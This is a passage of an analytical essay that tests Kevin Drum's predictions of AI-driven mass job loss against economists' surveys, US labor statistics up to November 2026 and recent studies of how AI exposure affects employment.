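Drum often complained of being ignored, but in the 2017 essay he mainly blamed politicians and commentators rather than economists. He objected that a 48-page report on AI from Obama's White House gave the economy less than a page, and that Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury secretary, thought the threat to jobs was 50 or 100 years away. He cited with approval the economists Larry Summers, who had rebuked Mnuchin, and Robert Shiller, who had suggested modest taxes on robots during the transition.

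His sharper remarks are in his blog posts, and their main targets were not academic economists either. In August 2017 he called the arguments of Surowiecki, a journalist, "embarrassing". He told people to pull their heads out of the sand in a post about Steven Rattner, a financier. He was gentler with Alex Tabarrok, an economist, saying he wasn't picking on him, though he warned that AI threatened university professors too. When he introduced his 2013 essay in Mother Jones, he expected economists to roll their eyes at his casual use of statistics.

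Some economists and think tanks made overconfident claims at the time. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, wrote in 2017 that there was "no basis" for claiming that automation would raise joblessness overall. Past data could not rule out such a rise from a technology that did not yet exist. The institute also put any such problem more than a decade away, which was close to Drum's date for the first visible effects. ITIF (2017), a think tank on technology policy, reviewed 702 occupations and estimated that at most about 10 percent of jobs were at risk. It found it hard to see how robots would replace social science research assistants, whose work looks much less safe in 2026. In *Robo-apocalypse?*, DeLong (2019) answered "Not in your lifetime".

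### What economists expect in 2026

Economists have become less sure. In April 2026 Semafor quoted a New York Times report that they were starting to take seriously the possibility that AI would soon disrupt the job market. In May the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of prominent US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years, and 41 of the 45 answered. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 percent agreed, with answers weighted by confidence. But more than half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers.

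The ten years run to 2036, about when Drum expected half of people to be jobless. But two of the panelists, Erik Hurst and James Stock, commented that displaced workers were more likely to leave the labor force, and the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work.

Karger and colleagues asked directly about the labor force in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. The last column of the table assumes rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

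| Group | People surveyed | Median for 2030 | Median for 2050 | 2050, with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 401 | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

If half of all workers lost their jobs and stopped looking, participation would fall to a little over 30 percent. No group's median forecast comes near that, even with AI close to Drum's human-level AI arriving fifteen years before he expected it. With rapid progress, the economists expected about 10 million jobs to be lost to AI by 2050. They also expected care and service work to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the labor force, which suggests they think people will still want or need other people to do it. But their combined forecasts gave about a one-in-seven chance that participation would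 be below 45 percent in that case.

These medians deserve only moderate weight because only about 3 percent of the experts the team contacted completed the survey. The rapid scenario also falls short of Drum's premise, since it covers most tasks rather than all of them, and people could find work in the rest. Economists who doubted that AI would transform growth mostly pointed to slow adoption, noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

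Drum thought the only serious way to disagree with him was to doubt that human-level AI was coming. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve.

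## What US jobs data show up to November 2026

By the usual measures, the US job market in late 2026 is about as healthy as it was when Drum wrote his essay. Most of the 2017 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2018). The 2026 figures come from Lichtenberg's *Welcome to the new zero* (2026) and Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026).

| | Late 2017 | November 2026 |
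|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Prime-age employment rate (ages 25 to 54) | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| Labor force participation (16 and over) | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Change in payrolls over the month | +148,000 | −6,000 |
| People unemployed for 27 weeks or more | 1.5 million | 1.9 million |
| Rise in hourly pay over the year | 2.5% | 3% |

The prime-age employment rate is the best of these measures for judging Drum's forecast. Unlike the unemployment rate, it reflects people who have stopped looking for work, and unlike overall participation, it changes little when more people retire. The rate is now above its peak before the 2008 recession. In November 2017 it was 79.0 percent, 1.3 points below that peak, according to CEPR (2017), a left-leaning think tank.

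Job growth is much weaker than in 2017, when employers added 2.1 million jobs, or about 175,000 a month. In the six months to November 2026, they added only 58,000 a month. The loss of 6,000 jobs in November is too small to be statistically significant, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' threshold for a monthly change is about 100,000.

### Why unemployment can fall without new jobs

Economists use "break-even" to mean the number of jobs employers must add each month to keep the unemployment rate constant. It depends on how fast the labor force grows. Suppose the adult population grows by 200,000 a month, 62 percent of the added people want to work, and unemployment is 4 percent. Employers then need to add about 119,000 jobs a month. If the population stops growing, they don't need to add any.

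The United States has moved most of the way from the first situation to the second. *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, by the Federal Reserve economists Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, puts break-even at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023, 10,000 by July 2025 and slightly below zero for the rest of that year. Most of the drop came from changes in unauthorized immigration. By the second half of 2025, about 55,000 more unauthorized immigrants were leaving each month than arriving. AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026) projects that migration of all kinds will reduce the population by 340,000 to 890,000 in 2026.

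Lichtenberg reported two estimates of the current figure: about 20,000 jobs a month from Bank of America and 50,000 from Oxford Economics. Recent job growth is above both, so unemployment should fall slightly.

Some of the gloomier coverage cites a fall in the labor force that is a statistical artifact. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the labor force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Berger explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates each January without revising the earlier months, which creates a false drop. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labor force grew by 337,000.

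Low break-even growth could still hide some job losses to AI, because people who lost their jobs to AI and gave up looking would lower participation, and with it the break-even figure, without raising unemployment. Cheremukhin and colleagues' estimate includes a gradual decline in participation, and they acknowledge that the causes of that decline are hard to separate. If participation had held steady, break-even at the end of 2025 would have been about 30,000 jobs a month. But if AI were pushing large numbers of people out of the labor force, the prime-age employment rate would be falling.

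Immigration also doesn't explain why pay is weak. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent. A shortage of workers alone would have led employers to bid up wages, so demand for workers has probably slowed along with the supply. AI may be one reason, and high interest rates are another.

### The occupations Drum expected to go early

The Bureau also asks employers each year how many people they employ in each occupation. The table gives rounded counts for May 2017 and May 2023. The later date is shortly after the deadline in Drum's forecast for truck drivers.

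| Occupation | May 2017 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,750,000 | 2,040,000 | +17% |
| Retail salespeople | 4,440,000 | 3,680,000 | −17% |
| Interpreters and translators | 53,000 | 52,000 | little change |
| Telemarketers | 190,000 | 82,000 | −57% |

Transcribers are missing because the Bureau divides them among several occupations, including medical transcriptionists, court reporters and typists.

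Drum expected millions of truck drivers to be out of work by about 2022. Instead, employers had about 300,000 more of them by May 2023, partly because Americans were buying more goods online that trucks had to carry. The number of retail salespeople fell, which is the direction Drum forecast, but this didn't require a machine that could do their job. Online shopping probably reduced demand for them, and the pandemic closed many stores. Retail employment had already begun to fall in 2017, with a loss of 67,000 jobs, before the AI Drum forecast could have been the cause.

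Telephone sales is Drum's best case. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* points out that the number of photographic process workers halved between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. Telemarketing jobs declined almost as fast. Call blocking and the move of call centers abroad contributed to that decline but have nothing to do with automation. Recorded sales calls and online advertising also contributed, and they count as automation in Drum's broad sense, though they aren't AI.

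The figures for translators are less informative. The survey omits the self-employed, and many translators are freelancers, who could lose much of their income without any change in the count. May 2023 was also only six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too early to judge how chatbots affected any of these occupations.

More recent figures for whole industries show no collapse. In November 2026, according to Rainey, retailers cut 6,000 jobs and transportation and warehousing companies cut 13,000, out of millions in each industry.

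### Drum's own test

In 2013 Drum listed five trends he would expect to see if automation was already displacing workers: a smaller share of people in work, fewer job openings, flat middle-class incomes, companies hoarding cash instead of investing it, and a falling labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers). In the passage that Birch reposted, he told readers to watch whether these trends reversed when the economy improved. If they didn't, he wrote, "it means we've already entered a new era." He repeated the list, without job openings, in Mother Jones in 2017 and said the trends would probably accelerate as automation developed into AI.

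The economy did improve, so the test applies. The employment rate for people of prime working age recovered, though it is still about a point below its 2000 record of nearly 82 percent. The share of all adults in work has fallen since Drum wrote his essay, from 60.1 percent in December 2017 to about 59.3 percent. Drum acknowledged in 2013 that aging partly explained the decline he saw then, and the prime-age figures suggest that it explains most of the drop since 2017.

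Job openings reached a record of about 12 million in 2022 and had fallen to about 7 million by 2025, still more than in 2017. Middle-class pay also did better than Drum expected for most of the period. After inflation, the median full-time worker earned several percent more in 2025 than in 2017, but in 2026 prices have been rising faster than average hourly pay.

Investment reversed most clearly, but this shows a flaw in Drum's test. He reasoned that automation would leave consumers with less money, so companies would expect weak sales and stop investing. He did not allow for what companies would spend on the machines themselves. In EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), the economist Jed Kolko says AI is plainly visible in capital spending figures but not in overall employment figures. By Drum's test, an investment boom is evidence against automation, even when companies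 are spending the money on AI.

The labor share is the trend that continued as he predicted. International Business Times reported in "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy..." (December 2026) that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The same measure was about 53 percent in 2017 and between 56 and 57 percent in 2000, so it has fallen about as far in the nine years since Drum's essay as in the 17 years before it. (His own figure of about 70 percent, from 2013, used a different measure.)

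The labor share falls when output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. In "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent..." (November 2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year. Real hourly pay fell about 0.7 percent. If both trends continued, the labor share would shrink by about 2.8 percent a year, or 1.4 percentage points. This is a rough estimate, because hourly pay excludes benefits and consumer prices differ from the prices of everything the economy produces.

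Drum expected the owners of robots to take a growing share of income because people would lose their jobs. So far, workers have received a smaller share of what the economy produces, which is consistent with owners taking more, but they have kept their jobs. Automation could cause this by weakening workers' bargaining power. Greater market power among large companies could also cause it, as could the profits of companies that sell chips and other equipment for the AI boom, and neither requires a machine to replace anyone.

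Productivity growth also falls short of the surge that Surowiecki said mass automation would produce. It is faster than in the years before Drum's essay, but close to the average since the Second World War. It may be much faster in the industries that use AI most. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, cited an estimate by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian that trend productivity growth in information, professional services and finance had risen from 2.2 to 5.0 percent a year since 2022. Basmajian thought AI had affected only about 15 percent of jobs, and an extra 2.8 points in 15 percent of the economy would add only about 0.4 points to national growth. The Financial Times, whose report Wilkins was summarizing, cautioned that the gains might come from employing fewer people rather than producing more.

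### Studies of AI's effect on jobs

National totals could hide job losses in particular occupations or age groups, so most researchers compare workers by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up.

Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among young workers. Workers in the exposed occupations were not leaving their jobs any faster than before, but they were taking longer to find new ones.

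A slowdown in hiring can raise unemployment a good deal without any extra layoffs, so a count of layoffs could miss an effect of AI. In a hypothetical example, 1.5 percent of workers become unemployed each month and 35 percent of the unemployed find a job, so unemployment settles at about 4.1 percent. If only 28 percent find a job each month, it settles at about 5.1 percent.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of US workers. In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to people of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The estimate controls for changes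 that affected a whole company, so a general hiring freeze at technology companies would not explain it. It could still partly reflect employers that cut back for other reasons and cut junior staff first. Other economists still cite the team's 2026 version as evidence of a sizeable decline.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months, when new graduates look for their first jobs, than in the rest of the year. They compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, then checked whether young graduates had done worse than older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise, even when they used a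 broader definition of unemployment that included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. The group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher under that definition.

This is good evidence against a sudden crisis for the class of 2026, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because the data come from a government survey of about 60,000 households and only a small fraction of those include a recent graduate.

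The largest estimate concerns jobs that employers never created. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported a calculation by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US. The two organizations calculated that there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. The actual number is about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

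The contrast with other jobs is better evidence than the gap itself, because a trend from 2005 to 2019 assumes that the labor force would keep growing as it did then, before immigration fell. Also, a huge hiring boom was just ending in early 2023. The researchers name that boom and higher interest rates as possible causes. They also found that entry-level positions made up a 3 to 8 percent smaller share of job postings than usual in industries that use AI heavily, but not in the economy as a whole.

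### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. If a graduate who would once have become a programmer now works in a café, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues would record one fewer young programmer, while Fairlie and Wu would record someone with a job. AI could therefore close off a career to many young people without raising their unemployment rate.

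Researchers also chose different starting points. Kaymak and the Stanford team measured changes from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared but employers were also hiring unusually freely, so part of the decline they found may be a return to normal. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the four previous summers. If AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, their comparison would understate its effect.

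Exposed occupations may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Kolko suggests that they might be more or less open to remote work or have fared differently in the pandemic. Remote work could matter a great deal, since employers may be reluctant to train beginners they seldom meet, or may hire abroad instead. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work was more common. Researchers also disagree about which occupations are exposed, and a measure based on the AI of 2023 may not accurately reflect what AI could do in 2026.

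The most plausible reading is that AI has begun to reduce hiring for some junior office jobs, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from those of other causes. Even if AI caused the whole white-collar gap of 1.5 million jobs, that is just under 1 percent of US employment. Much of the effect may be yet to come, since only 15 percent of workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus. The median Metaculus forecast is that total employment will be 0.5 percent lower by 2030 and 4 percent lower by 2035. A 4 percent fall would mean more than 6 million lost jobs, which is severe but less than a tenth of what Drum thought possible by about 2037.
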